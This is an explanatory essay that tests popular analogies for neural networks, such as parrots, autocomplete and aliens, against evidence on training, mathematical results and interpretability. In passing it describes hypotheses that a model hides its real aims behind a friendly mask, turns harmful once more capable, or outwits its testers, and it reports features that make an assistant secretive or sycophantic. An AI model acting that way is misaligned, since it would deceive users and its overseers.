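# Analogies for neural networks, and how well their predictions have held up

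## How neural networks are trained, and how to test an analogy for them

People compare neural networks to more familiar things to explain how these AI systems work or to predict what they will do. A neural network is a computer program that learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Today's chatbots and coding agents are neural networks. Writers on the risks of AI have compared them to evolved organisms, animals, aliens, genies, actors, parrots, buggy software and employees. Each analogy suggests what to expect about how a network learns, what goals it develops, how it interprets instructions or how it goes wrong. Some of these analogies were made before today's systems existed, when people had little else to reason from. As of December 2026, there is a good deal of evidence to test them against.

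### From random weights to an assistant

A neural network is a long calculation. Text or an image goes in as a list of numbers. The program multiplies these by other numbers, adds up the products, applies a simple rule to the totals and passes the results to the next layer, which does the same. The multipliers are the network's weights, and a large language model (a network that reads and produces text) has many billions of them. The weights start out random rather than being chosen by hand, so at first the network produces noise.

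Gradient descent turns the noise into something useful. The training software runs the network on some examples and computes a single number, the loss, that measures how wrong the network was. It then works out, for every weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In symbols, each weight *w* becomes *w* − η × ∂L/∂*w*, where L is the loss and η is a small step size.

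Suppose a network has a single weight, *w* = 2, which multiplies its input. For the input 3 the right answer is 9, but the network gives 6, so the squared error is 9. The slope of that error with respect to *w* is 2 × (6 − 9) × 3 = −18, which is negative, so raising *w* slightly lowers the error. With a learning rate of η = 0.01, the weight goes from 2 to 2.18, the output from 6 to 6.54, and the error from 9 to about 6.05. Training a real network repeats this step many times, adjusting all the weights at once.

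The first stage of training a language model is pre-training, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large corpus of web pages, books and computer code. At each position the model gives a probability to every possible next piece, usually a word or part of a word. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the piece that came next. If the text runs "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and the model gave "Canberra" a probability of 30%, the loss at that point is −ln 0.3, or about 1.2. Gradient descent then shifts some probability towards "Canberra" and away from "Sydney". No one has to label the data, because the correct answer is always the next piece of the text. A network that gets good at this has learned grammar, a great many facts, and much about how different sorts of people write. It is still awkward to use, because it may follow a question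 with more questions, as in an exam paper, instead of answering it.

Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. It commonly starts by training the network to predict good replies to requests, written by people or other models. Reinforcement learning comes next. The model produces its own outputs, a grader (a program, a person or another model) scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

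Suppose the model attempts a programming problem eight times, and a grader runs each attempt against a set of tests. Two attempts pass and score 1, and six fail and score 0, so the average is 0.25. In the simplest versions of the method, the update moves the weights to change the log-probability of each attempt in proportion to its score minus the average. That difference is +0.75 for each passing attempt and −0.25 for each failing one. The same +0.75 applies to every word of a passing attempt, including any that did nothing to make it pass.

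Much of the argument about analogies depends on details of the training process. Gradient descent changes every weight directly, using information about which way to move each one. A grader that checks only outputs gives an incorrect answer that passes its tests the same reward as a correct one. Many different settings of the weights would do equally well on the training examples but behave differently on inputs unlike them, so a good training score doesn't establish how the model will generalise to such inputs. The weights usually stay fixed once people start using the model, and what it does in a conversation depends on those weights and the text it is given.

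### What an analogy infers

An analogical argument compares a familiar thing, the source, with the thing in question, the target, which here is a neural network. In the form given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), the source is similar to the target in certain known respects and has some further feature, so we infer that the target has that feature too, or one like it. The conclusion never follows with certainty, and the support for it can range from strong to almost none.

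A case from pharmacology shows why some analogies predict well. In 1934 a pharmacologist named Schaumann was testing synthetic compounds, similar to morphine in chemical structure, as treatments for spasms. One of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, which until then only morphine had done. He guessed that meperidine might share morphine's other effects, and tests on animals and eventually on people showed that it was an effective painkiller. The guess was good because morphine curls tails and dulls pain by acting on the same receptors in the nervous system, and meperidine acts on them too. The curled tails were a sign of this shared cause, though Schaumann could not have known it, because nobody identified the receptors until the 1970s.

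The philosopher Thomas Reid argued in 1785 that other planets might well have inhabitants, because they orbit the sun as the Earth does, they turn on an axis, and several have moons. These similarities are real and more numerous than Schaumann's, but they do little to produce life, so adding to the list would hardly have strengthened the argument.

The philosopher of science Mary Hesse put this point into a table, with the features of the source in one column and those of the target in the other. Similarities run across the table, and causal relations run down each column. Even many similarities give little support to a prediction unless the shared features are causally linked to the predicted one in the source, and the same link could operate in the target. In *A causal approach to analogy*, the philosopher Wolfgang Pietsch argues that a predictive analogy holds if the differences between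 source and target are causally irrelevant to the thing predicted. A circumstance is irrelevant if changing it, against a given background, makes no difference to the outcome. For example, a drug trial on mice is informative about people to the extent that the differences between mice and people don't affect how the drug acts.

This is harder to apply to a neural network than it seems, because the causes are often exactly what is in dispute. Pietsch quotes Paul Bartha, a leading writer on analogy, as saying that nobody has found an acceptable set of rules for valid analogical inference, and that there is "not even a plausible candidate". So someone has to examine each analogy individually and, if possible, test it.

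### The charge of selective choice

In *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies* (2024), Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes about the future of AI, complained that people who argue about AI risk mostly skip this work. He had collected ten comparisons from public debate, including a superior alien species (from the computer scientist Stuart Russell), an unseen actress playing a part (from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of AI catastrophe) and nuclear weapons (from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks). He thought such comparisons give listeners the impression of a specific, credible model of AI when no such model exists.

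Barnett separates three uses of an analogy: explaining a new concept, evoking a picture in someone's head, and serving as one example from a reference class, a set of similar cases used to estimate how often something happens (the base rate). He objects to the first two only when people treat the explanation or the picture as an argument. The third is an argument, but a weak one until somebody searches for all the relevant cases instead of just those that suit their conclusion.

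Barnett's main example comes from a podcast interview with Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI risk. She passed on a comparison between training an AI and raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee. Even if the animal is charming and carefully raised, "it could just tear off your face when it's an adult". Barnett asked why the comparison used a chimpanzee when a golden retriever would have been equally valid. He makes the same complaint about the argument from human evolution, since training could just as well be compared to what a person learns within a lifetime. The chimpanzee example shows that a well-raised creature can turn out dangerous, but it gives no reason to think this is likely.

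This criticism of the chimpanzee as evidence seems right. But the retriever is no better, and experiments can't decide between the two animals, so it is more useful to ask about causes. A hand-reared chimpanzee is dangerous because it inherits a strength and a temperament that upbringing does not remove. A network starts from random weights and inherits no temperament, but pre-training gives it many dispositions before anyone begins to shape it into an assistant. It is fair to ask whether post-training replaces these dispositions or only hides them, and experiments can test this.

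One reply from Barnett's critics is that an analogy can be good for making a single point, however much the two things differ in other ways. Physics textbooks compare electromagnetic waves to waves on a shaken string, and students accept the comparison even though string has properties that electromagnetic waves lack. On this view, the test of an analogy is whether it shows what the speaker wanted to show, and it makes no sense to ask whether AI is *overall* more like an alien or a dog. This reply works well for people who use analogies carefully, but less well for a listener who hears "alien" and imagines the invasion from the films.

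In the comments on Barnett's post, Chris Leong proposed pairing each analogy with a plausible rival and explaining why one's own is better, or where AI falls between the two. He thought the interview with Cotra had come close to this, because the host later compared AI to a tool, like Google Maps. Barnett replied that this was a weak rival because few informed optimists would defend it. So pairing helps only if the rival is an analogy the other side would choose.

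David Manheim raised a harder objection, that Barnett had nothing better to offer. Barnett had said he expected AIs to grow up inside human society, learn from human data and fill roles that people design for them, and he called this a straightforward extrapolation of current trends. Manheim replied that extrapolating without an explicit model is "reasoning by analogy with extra steps", and that with an open analogy, everyone can at least see the argument. He also doubted that base rates would settle much, because people can always dispute which cases belong in the reference class.

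Manheim was right that in early 2024 neither side had a detailed model of the systems they were arguing about, which mostly didn't exist yet. But the two sides disagree less than they seem to, because nearly everyone accepts that analogies are weak evidence, that a counter-analogy is a fair answer to an analogy, and that a working model or a direct measurement overrides both. Charles Darwin treated his best-known analogy this way. He wrote that the comparison with the breeding of domestic animals made natural selection probable only "in some very slight degree", and then tested whether the hypothesis would explain a large number of facts.

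### Why the choice matters

Matthijs Maas counted 55 analogies for AI in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*. He sorted them by whether they describe what AI is (a brain, an alien), how it works (an evolutionary process, a pattern-matcher), how people relate to it (a tool, an animal), what it is for (an adviser, a weapon) or what its side effects are (a pollutant). He also listed the policy concerns that each analogy emphasizes. For example, calling AI a black box emphasizes accountability, while calling it a product suggests that product-safety law covers it and draws attention away from risks that arise during development.

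Sometimes a lot of money depends on the choice of analogy. In lawsuits over image generators, artists have argued that the models are collage tools that store compressed copies of their pictures, which would suggest copyright infringement. Critics of that argument compare a model to an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a painting but keeps no copy, which would suggest that training is lawful.

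Maas does not try to rank the 55 metaphors. He holds that a metaphor cannot really be wrong, only more or less suitable for some purpose. That may be true of a metaphor as a whole, but a prediction drawn from it can be wrong. The dispute over image generators, for example, depends partly on what the models store, which can be checked.

Psychologists have measured how much a single metaphor can influence people's opinions, though about crime and not AI. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in an invented city. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half read that it was a virus infecting the city. Both versions gave the same statistics. When asked what the city should do, 74% of those who read about a beast proposed enforcement, such as more police and jails, compared with 56% of those who read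 about a virus. Only 3% named the metaphor as the most influential part of the report, while most named the statistics.

Other researchers had trouble replicating the effect. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, ran four experiments with an added neutral version, which called crime a "problem", and found that the choice of word made no difference. Their first three experiments were too small to rule out a small effect, but they planned the fourth with enough people to detect one. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, answered that the Steen group had counted neighbourhood watch schemes as enforcement, whereas Americans by 2014 saw them as closer to social reform. When they re-sorted the answers, the effect came back. The re-sorting alone would not persuade a sceptic,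 because the combined data had pointed the other way under the old sorting.

The new experiment in the 2015 paper is more convincing. It left out the disputed option and asked 521 people to choose between street patrols and better education. Of those who had read about a beast, 61.0% chose patrols, compared with 53.4% of those who had read about a virus. That gap is under 8 points, whereas the 2011 study, with a different task, found 18. Republicans and Democrats in the new experiment differed by about 22 points. So a metaphor probably does shift people's judgement modestly, and other data in the 2015 paper suggest that it does so whether or not they remember the word afterwards. Someone who has heard for years that AI is an alien, or autocomplete, would do well to check which of their beliefs come from that comparison.

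### Putting a prediction to the test

The check has four steps, and they apply equally to parrots, genies and employees.

The first step in testing an analogy is to state its prediction in a form that evidence could contradict, and to say who made it. The chimpanzee is only an image until someone turns it into a prediction, such as "A model that behaves well throughout its training will turn to harmful behaviour once it becomes more capable." This wording shows what one would have to measure.

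The next step is to check whether anyone made the prediction before the evidence came in. With 55 comparisons available, a person can find one that fits almost any result after the fact, and such a fit shows only that the comparison is flexible. Schaumann's guess about meperidine deserves credit because it came before the tests on pain. A comparison adopted later can still be a good way to explain a finding.

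The next step is to examine the evidence, including what the experimenters did, which models they tested, and what they found. Leong's advice about rivals is useful here too. A result supports an analogy only to the extent that a serious rival would have led people to expect a different result. If a dog, a child and a chimpanzee would all repeat what earns a reward, then seeing a network do the same gives no reason to prefer one of those analogies over the others.

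The last step is to give one of four verdicts.

| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Held | The evidence matches the prediction in the form in which people made it |
| Held in part | The effect appears only in some models or settings, or is weaker than the analogy implied |
| Failed | Evidence that could have supported the prediction went against it |
| Not tested | Nobody has run an experiment that could tell, or the systems in question do not yet exist |

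Each prediction gets its own verdict, so the same source can receive several different ones. An analogy can also be useful even when its prediction fails. In the nineteenth century, some physicists supposed that atoms give off light much as tuning forks give off sound, so they searched the spectra of the elements for harmonic patterns. Quantum theory later explained the spectra in an entirely different way, but the analogy had given the physicists something definite to look for.

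Verdicts on neural networks also go out of date quickly. A failure in a model from 2022 may not appear in its successors, and good behaviour in current models is limited evidence about much more capable ones. Several of the most serious predictions concern systems that can outwit the people who test them, so the correct verdict on those predictions may remain "not tested" for some time.

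## Parrots and autocomplete: whether models only recombine text

Several well-known analogies suggest that language models are much less than they seem, comparing a chatbot to a parrot repeating phrases, a bigger version of the autocomplete on a phone, or a blurry copy of the web. People often use these analogies to dismiss worries about AI, arguing that a system that only rearranges old text can't do anything very new or dangerous. There is now good evidence to test this claim about what models can do.

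### What the parrot paper claimed

Bender, Gebru and colleagues introduced the phrase "stochastic parrot" in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). "Stochastic" means involving chance. They described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using probabilities about how they combine but "without any reference to meaning". Their reason was that the training data contain only the words, not what the writers meant by them. People who talk to each other have something to convey and keep track of what the listener knows. Bender and colleagues argued that a model has never done either, so its text doesn't come from any intention or model of the world. In their view, readers supply the meaning themselves because they are used to text written by people who meant something by it.

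*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* warned about bias, and about fluent text for which nobody is accountable. In one of its examples, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after translation software turned his Facebook post, "good morning", into "attack them". In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, the psychologist Zhicheng Lin (2026) points out that the phrase "stochastic parrots" was later separated from this argument and became a general theory of what models are. Lin calls such slogans folk theories. The dispute continues, and two of the *Stochastic Parrots* authors published updates in 2026, according to *🎯🦜* (Salvaggio, 2026), a close reading of the original passage.

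The comparison accurately describes pre-training, because the loss measures only how well the network predicts the next piece of text. It doesn't settle whether a network trained this way can do more than shuffle phrases. Emily Bender, the linguist who led the paper, thinks it can't. In a lecture covered by The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*, she said that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared the model to a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that answers questions at random.

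Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, also objects that people who cite test scores infer a general ability from a finite set of questions, without a theory of how the system gets the answers. The 2021 paper had made a similar complaint about some earlier models, which did well on tests of understanding by exploiting accidental cues in the questions, as became clear once researchers removed the cues. The complaint is reasonable, and it suggests that researchers could get better evidence by setting problems whose answers nobody has ever written down, or by looking inside the network.

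### Why predicting text does not cap ability

Suppose a network reaches the line "347 × 286 = 99,242" during pre-training and has not seen it before. If the network has learned only that the answer has five digits, and spreads its probability evenly over the 90,000 possibilities, its loss for the whole answer is ln 90,000, or about 11.4. If it has also learned that a final 7 times a final 6 gives a final 2, 9,000 candidates remain and the loss is 9.1. If it can also estimate the answer to within a range of 1,000, about 100 candidates remain and the loss is 4.6. A network that actually multiplies gives almost all its probability to the right answer, so its loss is close to zero.

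So gradient descent favors each step from guessing products towards calculating them. Training may never find the full method, and the network may have too few layers to carry it out in a single pass, but the training objective favors improvement until the network actually multiplies. Similarly, the best way to predict a strong player's next move in a chess record is to work out which moves are good.

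The writer Ted Chiang called ChatGPT "a blurry JPEG of the web" in the *New Yorker* in 2023. The JPEG image format saves space by discarding detail, and Chiang thought ChatGPT treated the web's text similarly. He also observed that the best way to compress a million worked sums would be to derive the rules of arithmetic and store a calculator program. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, often got sums with larger numbers wrong, so he concluded that it had not derived the rules. That was a fair conclusion about GPT-3, but it didn't establish the limits of later models.

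Predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Someone who writes "8,633 = 89 × 97" may have picked the two primes first and multiplied them, which is easy, but the predictor is given 8,633 first and has to find its factors. Eliezer Yudkowsky made this kind of argument in 2023 in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*.

The results for GPT-3 show that loss is a poor guide to ability. Barak (2023), in *Metaphors for AI, and why I don’t like them*, compared a version with 13 billion weights to the full one with 175 billion. The loss fell from 1.97 to 1.73, which corresponds to a rise from 14% to 17.7% in the typical probability given to the correct next piece of text. The larger model was therefore only slightly better at parroting text. But on three-digit subtraction, where random guessing would almost never succeed, its accuracy was 94.2%, against 9.2% for the smaller one. Subtraction makes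 up so little of the training text that learning it hardly changes the average loss.

### Problems with no answer to copy

A sceptic can still suspect that test questions leaked into the training data, which does sometimes happen. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4, which did extremely well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones. Leaked solutions can't explain success on open problems in mathematics, because those problems have no known solutions.

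In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, Paul Erdős's 1946 claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported that month in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Anthropic's model Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI described in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the day after its release.

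These are not isolated cases. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December 2026 post by djbinder on the forum LessWrong, found that 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. Counterexamples, which might need only a lucky search, made up a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

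One defense of the parrot analogy is that people did the real thinking. Alpöge guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis, though by his own account Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. But in October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by a model that had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* and a report by Retraction Watch, the manuscripts contained solutions or progress on 372 problems, and OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error.

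Another defence is that a strict checker can make lucky guessing succeed by discarding the failures. But if each of 1,000 steps had an independent 90% chance of being right, the whole argument would be right less than once in 10^45 attempts. Checking each step as it comes improves these odds enormously, but the model still has to propose good steps. Lin gives the checker a large share of the credit for several earlier mathematical discoveries made with AI, and expects the method to work less well where nobody can score the answers clearly.

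The proofs do, in some sense, recombine known techniques, but so do most proofs by people. If "recombining" covers a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, then we can't infer any limit on a model's abilities from calling it a recombiner.

The best defence is that today's systems differ from the ones Bender and her colleagues described in 2021. Reinforcement learning makes correct answers more likely because they are correct, at least where the grader can tell, and models now use tools. Lin reports that GeneGPT, which connects a language model to genetics databases, scored 0.83 on a genomics test, while models without such tools scored at most 0.44. These changes are a good reason not to blame the 2021 paper for not predicting the systems of 2026, but they don't justify calling current models parrots. The prediction that models can't produce correct results missing from their data has failed for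 current models, and so has any reassurance based on it. The proofs don't show what goals, if any, these models have.

### Planning a rhyme

A language model produces text one piece at a time, but that doesn't rule out preparing for later words, just as a person who speaks one word at a time may know how the sentence will end. The autocomplete comparison suggests that a model does no such preparation.

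Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* in 2025. They gave the model Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". They then examined its features, which are patterns of activity inside the network that correspond to recognisable concepts. Features for "rabbit" and for "habit", another possible rhyme, were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green".

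The intervention makes this convincing because it shows that the early activity helped determine the line and didn't merely accompany it. The result also shows how next-word training can produce planning, because a network can predict the middle of a line of verse more easily if it has worked out how the line will end. The plan covered only a few words in a small model, so it is weak evidence about long-range schemes, but the prediction that models would not look ahead was wrong.

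### Copying and brittle answers

Models do sometimes repeat their training text word for word. Bender, Gebru and colleagues cited work in which researchers extracted personal details from a language model, and larger models were more vulnerable than smaller ones. Repetition in the corpus helps explain this copying, because when a licence or a famous speech appears thousands of times, storing it exactly is an efficient way to lower the loss. Lin notes that copying is most common with boilerplate and famous passages, while most output recombines patterns from many sources. The evidence therefore supports the prediction that models memorise, but not the claim that they do nothing else. The blurry JPEG analogy fits this evidence better than the parrot, provided it allows for some passages being stored exactly.

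Familiar wording can also mislead a model. Mitchell describes a study in which researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to simple word problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The smaller kiwis still count, so the answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but a model that subtracts them gets 185. All the models in the study did substantially worse with such additions. A likely explanation, and one that fits the parrot analogy, is that nearly every number in a school problem matters, so the most typical continuation uses the 5.

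Those models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones do better but still have the problem. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., November 2026) found that the five best models each answered at least 96% of easy questions correctly on one try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants. Most of the wrong answers came from misreading images, so reliance on familiar wording can explain only part of the gap. The prediction that small changes to a familiar problem will make models fail has partly held up.

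### Models as cultural technologies

A more careful version of the idea drops the parrot analogy but still emphasizes human text. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares models to writing, print, libraries, markets and bureaucracies, all of which let people use what other people know. A market price, for example, compresses what many buyers and sellers know into one number, losing most of the detail but keeping something useful. Similarly, someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is indirectly using what thousands of earlier job applicants wrote. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, a coauthor of the paper, defines a cultural technology as one that changes how ideas pass from mind to mind. Shalizi (2025) calls language models "a new form of information retrieval".

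In *The metaphors of artificial intelligence* (2024), Mitchell took the variety of metaphors as a sign of how much researchers disagree about these systems. The choice of metaphor also affects arguments about copyright. Her Yale Review essay describes how Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, defended training on copyrighted books by comparing it to a person reading textbooks. That defence would not work if the model were compared to a library. The evidence on memorisation fits neither comparison well, since a model keeps exact copies of some texts and only general patterns from most.

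The cultural technology view is more useful than the parrot because it predicts where models will fail. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues expect models to be most accurate in situations common in the training data and least accurate in rare or new ones. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as social technology*, attribute this to a trade-off in statistical training, which gives up some accuracy on rare cases to do better on common ones. The kiwi problem fits this prediction, but the mathematics results count heavily against the strong form of the prediction, since an open problem is about as new as a problem can be. Reinforcement learning probably explains much of the difference. Where a program can check answers, a model can practise on far more problems than people have ever written up. The prediction has held in part, and it is now most likely to hold in unusual cases where answers are hard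 to check, such as a rare legal dispute or a custom in a small community.

Farrell and Shalizi add that a model's output may give no sign that a question is beyond its abilities. Researchers can check this by comparing a model's confidence with its accuracy. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) found that the two matched closely on exam questions after pre-training and less closely after post-training. Exam questions are common in training data, however, so a fair test would repeat the comparison on questions that are rare in that data.

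The view also suggests that models may make culture more uniform, though its proponents think models could be designed to do the opposite. Lin gathers some early evidence. Readers judged stories written with a model's help to be individually more creative, but the stories were more alike. In a collection of over four million artworks, average novelty fell among artists who used AI, while the most novel content became more novel. This prediction has also held in part, and the effect depends greatly on how people use the models. An artist who generates thousands of images and keeps twenty will get more variety than someone who accepts the first result.

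## Aliens: how far a model's concepts and workings differ from ours

Some people who think the parrot makes language models sound too simple compare them to aliens instead. Stuart Russell has said that building AI is "sort of like" inviting a superior alien species to be our slaves forever. The podcast host Rob Wiblin compared the problem to predicting how octopuses will think before any octopus exists, when the only animal to study is an ancestral sea snail. The best-known version is a drawing, which spread online from late 2022, of a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's stories, wearing a small smiley-face mask. The monster represents the network that pre-training produces, and the mask represents the friendly manner that post-training adds.

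Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, take the drawing to mean that the network has aims of its own and plays a helpful assistant only for inscrutable reasons. Many people who share the drawing may mean only that the network behind the mask is strange, a much weaker claim.

In the newest version of the analogy, *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues that machine intelligence comes from a fundamentally different process than human intelligence, so we can't assume it will generalise from human principles as people do. This is a better argument than the drawing because it gives a cause for the difference. But the aliens of fiction are strange partly because they have never met us, whereas a language model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing. The evidence can help show whether the unfamiliar process or the familiar material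 matters more.

Calling a model alien implies at least four predictions: people wouldn't recognise its concepts, it would reach its answers by methods people don't use, it would make mistakes people don't make, and it would want things people find incomprehensible. Some of these predictions can hold while others fail. A pocket calculator, for example, adds by a method no person uses but has no desires. This section does not assess the prediction about motives, because it depends on how models acquire characters and respond to reward, which needs a different kind of evidence.

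### How to compare two sets of concepts

A network turns each input into a list of numbers, called its representation of that input. To compare two networks, researchers look at how each one relates different inputs to one another. They can't compare the lists number by number, because the fortieth number in one has no particular connection to the fortieth in the other, and the lists may have different lengths.

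Suppose researchers show two networks the same 1,000 photographs. For each photograph, they list the ten others that the first network represents most similarly, do the same for the second network, and count how many photographs are on both lists. If the lists share four photographs on average, the score is 0.4. Chance would give about 0.01. This measure, called the overlap of nearest neighbours, depends only on which items are close together.

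Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses every pair of photographs. Each network yields a table of how similar it represents each photograph to be to each of the others. Researchers adjust the tables so that every row and column averages zero, and then compute a kind of correlation between them. If the adjusted tables are *K* and *L*, the score is

CKA = Σ *K*ᵢⱼ*L*ᵢⱼ / √(Σ *K*ᵢⱼ² × Σ *L*ᵢⱼ²)

The score is 1 if one table is a scaled copy of the other. It should be close to 0 if the tables are unrelated, but large networks can score well above 0 by chance.

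A third test is model stitching, which *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) calls rigorous. Researchers connect the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a simple adapter. If the hybrid works, the second network can use the first one's representations.

### Whether models converge

Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that networks represent the world more similarly as they improve, because they all approach the same statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. A photograph of a red ball and the words "a red ball" are like two shadows of the same ball. Huh and colleagues found that better language models arranged captions more like a vision model arranged the matching pictures. They scored this similarity by how many nearest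 neighbours each caption and its picture shared. The highest score was only about 0.16 out of 1, and they left open whether the agreement was weak or was strong but obscured by noise.

If the hypothesis is right, it counts against alien concepts in general, because any system that predicts well enough, whatever its origin, would end up with roughly the same concepts as other good predictors.

Researchers disagree about how well the idea that models converge has held up. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence that models converge with each other, and even with the human brain, "already overwhelming", but acknowledges that there is no agreement on what they converge to. But *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), which compared language models of 1.5 to 72 billion weights, found that untrained networks with random weights were more alike than trained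 ones. The untrained networks scored 0.864 on CKA, a measure of similarity, and the trained ones scored 0.612. Much of the similarity therefore came from the networks' common design, and training had made them less alike. The remaining convergence was mostly in how the models process their input, and less in the later computation that produces an answer.

An untrained network has no concepts, so a CKA of 0.864 can't be evidence of shared ones. This weakens many earlier claims of convergence, but it also means the drop to 0.612 isn't good evidence of diverging concepts. CKA needs to be corrected for the similarity it would show even without shared concepts.

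Gröger and colleagues (2026) made such a correction in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They shuffled the inputs so that one network's representation of an item was compared with the other's representation of a random item, and used the scores from many shuffles as a baseline. According to the summary in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), CKA then largely stopped rising with model size, but larger models still shared more neighbours. They agreed more about which items are close to each other, but not more about how close. Gröger and colleagues called this weaker, local agreement "Aristotelian".

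Studies of this kind often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the highest score. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, showed that correcting this maximum can itself remove the trend in CKA, so whether networks converge globally remains open. The agreement about neighbours is the safer finding because it holds in both analyses.

Even this agreement may come from models learning which words tend to appear together in the text they all read, rather than from shared deep concepts. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) tested four models on two kinds of word pairs. Words related by topic, such as "doctor" and "hospital", reliably clustered together in three of the models, but true synonyms that look nothing alike did so in only one. If the models shared deep concepts, synonyms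 should have clustered at least as reliably.

For language models, this explanation counts against the alien analogy nearly as much as the Platonic one would, since they are all trained on human writing. But it gives much less reason to expect a future system to resemble us if it learned mainly from something else, such as trial and error in a simulated world.

### Comparisons with the brain

Brain recordings allow a more direct comparison with people. In a typical study, volunteers in a scanner listen to a story. Researchers give the same story to a language model and fit a formula that predicts the activity at each point in the brain from the model's representations. They then test the formula on passages they did not use to fit it.

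*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) used such studies to test the platonic hypothesis. If models get closer to a true picture of the world as they improve, and brains have a similar picture, then larger and more competent models should match brains better. The review concluded that the studies broadly supported this prediction.

A model's representations can match brain activity well for shallow reasons. Feghhi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, re-examined several popular sets of brain recordings and found that much of the match came from simple properties of the text, such as the length of a sentence and its position in the passage. Both brain activity and a model's representations change with these properties, whether or not the two share any concepts. The brain studies therefore support some similarity between models and people, but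 their scores probably overstate it.

### Features that people can name

Researchers can also look for individual concepts inside a model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), the study that found Claude 3.5 Haiku planning its rhymes, also examined how the model gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Largely the same features represented smallness and opposites in all three languages, while other features determined the language of the answer. This overlap suggests that the model has a shared concept of smallness and does more than store phrases.

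Some familiar features represent character traits. Marks and colleagues describe earlier work on features for sycophancy, secrecy and sarcasm, which are strongly active when a model reads text in which people show those traits. When researchers artificially activated these features, the assistant became sycophantic, secretive or sarcastic. Features also tend to keep their meaning through post-training. This suggests that the mask and the creature behind it share a set of concepts, most of which the network learned from human text.

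Researchers may be overlooking the concepts least like ours. To label a feature, they usually read the passages in which it is most active and look for what those passages share. They can easily name a feature if every passage mentions a bridge, but if the passages share something that the network uses and no person would notice, the feature looks like noise and rarely appears in a published diagram. The tools also make assumptions about how a network stores concepts, and could miss any it stores differently. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their method gave them a satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

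A long list of recognisable features shows that a model has many human concepts, but not what share of its concepts are human. A fairer test would be to predict the model's behaviour from the named features alone and measure how much remained unexplained. So far, the prediction that a language model's concepts would be mostly unrecognisable has failed for the part of the model that researchers can read, and nobody has properly tested it for the rest.

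### How a model adds 36 and 59

A model that shares our concepts may still use unfamiliar methods. People learn at school to add 36 and 59 by starting with the last digits. They add 6 and 9 to get 15, write 5 and carry 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9, which gives 95. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added the same numbers when it had to answer at once.

In the early layers, features represented each number with different levels of precision. Some were active for numbers close to 36, and others for any number ending in 6. The calculation then followed two main paths in parallel.

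One path approximated the sum, with features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 together activating a feature for a sum near 92. The other path handled only the last digit. One of its features, much like an entry in a memorised addition table, responded when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9, and activated a feature for sums ending in 5. Later layers combined the two results, and the model answered 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

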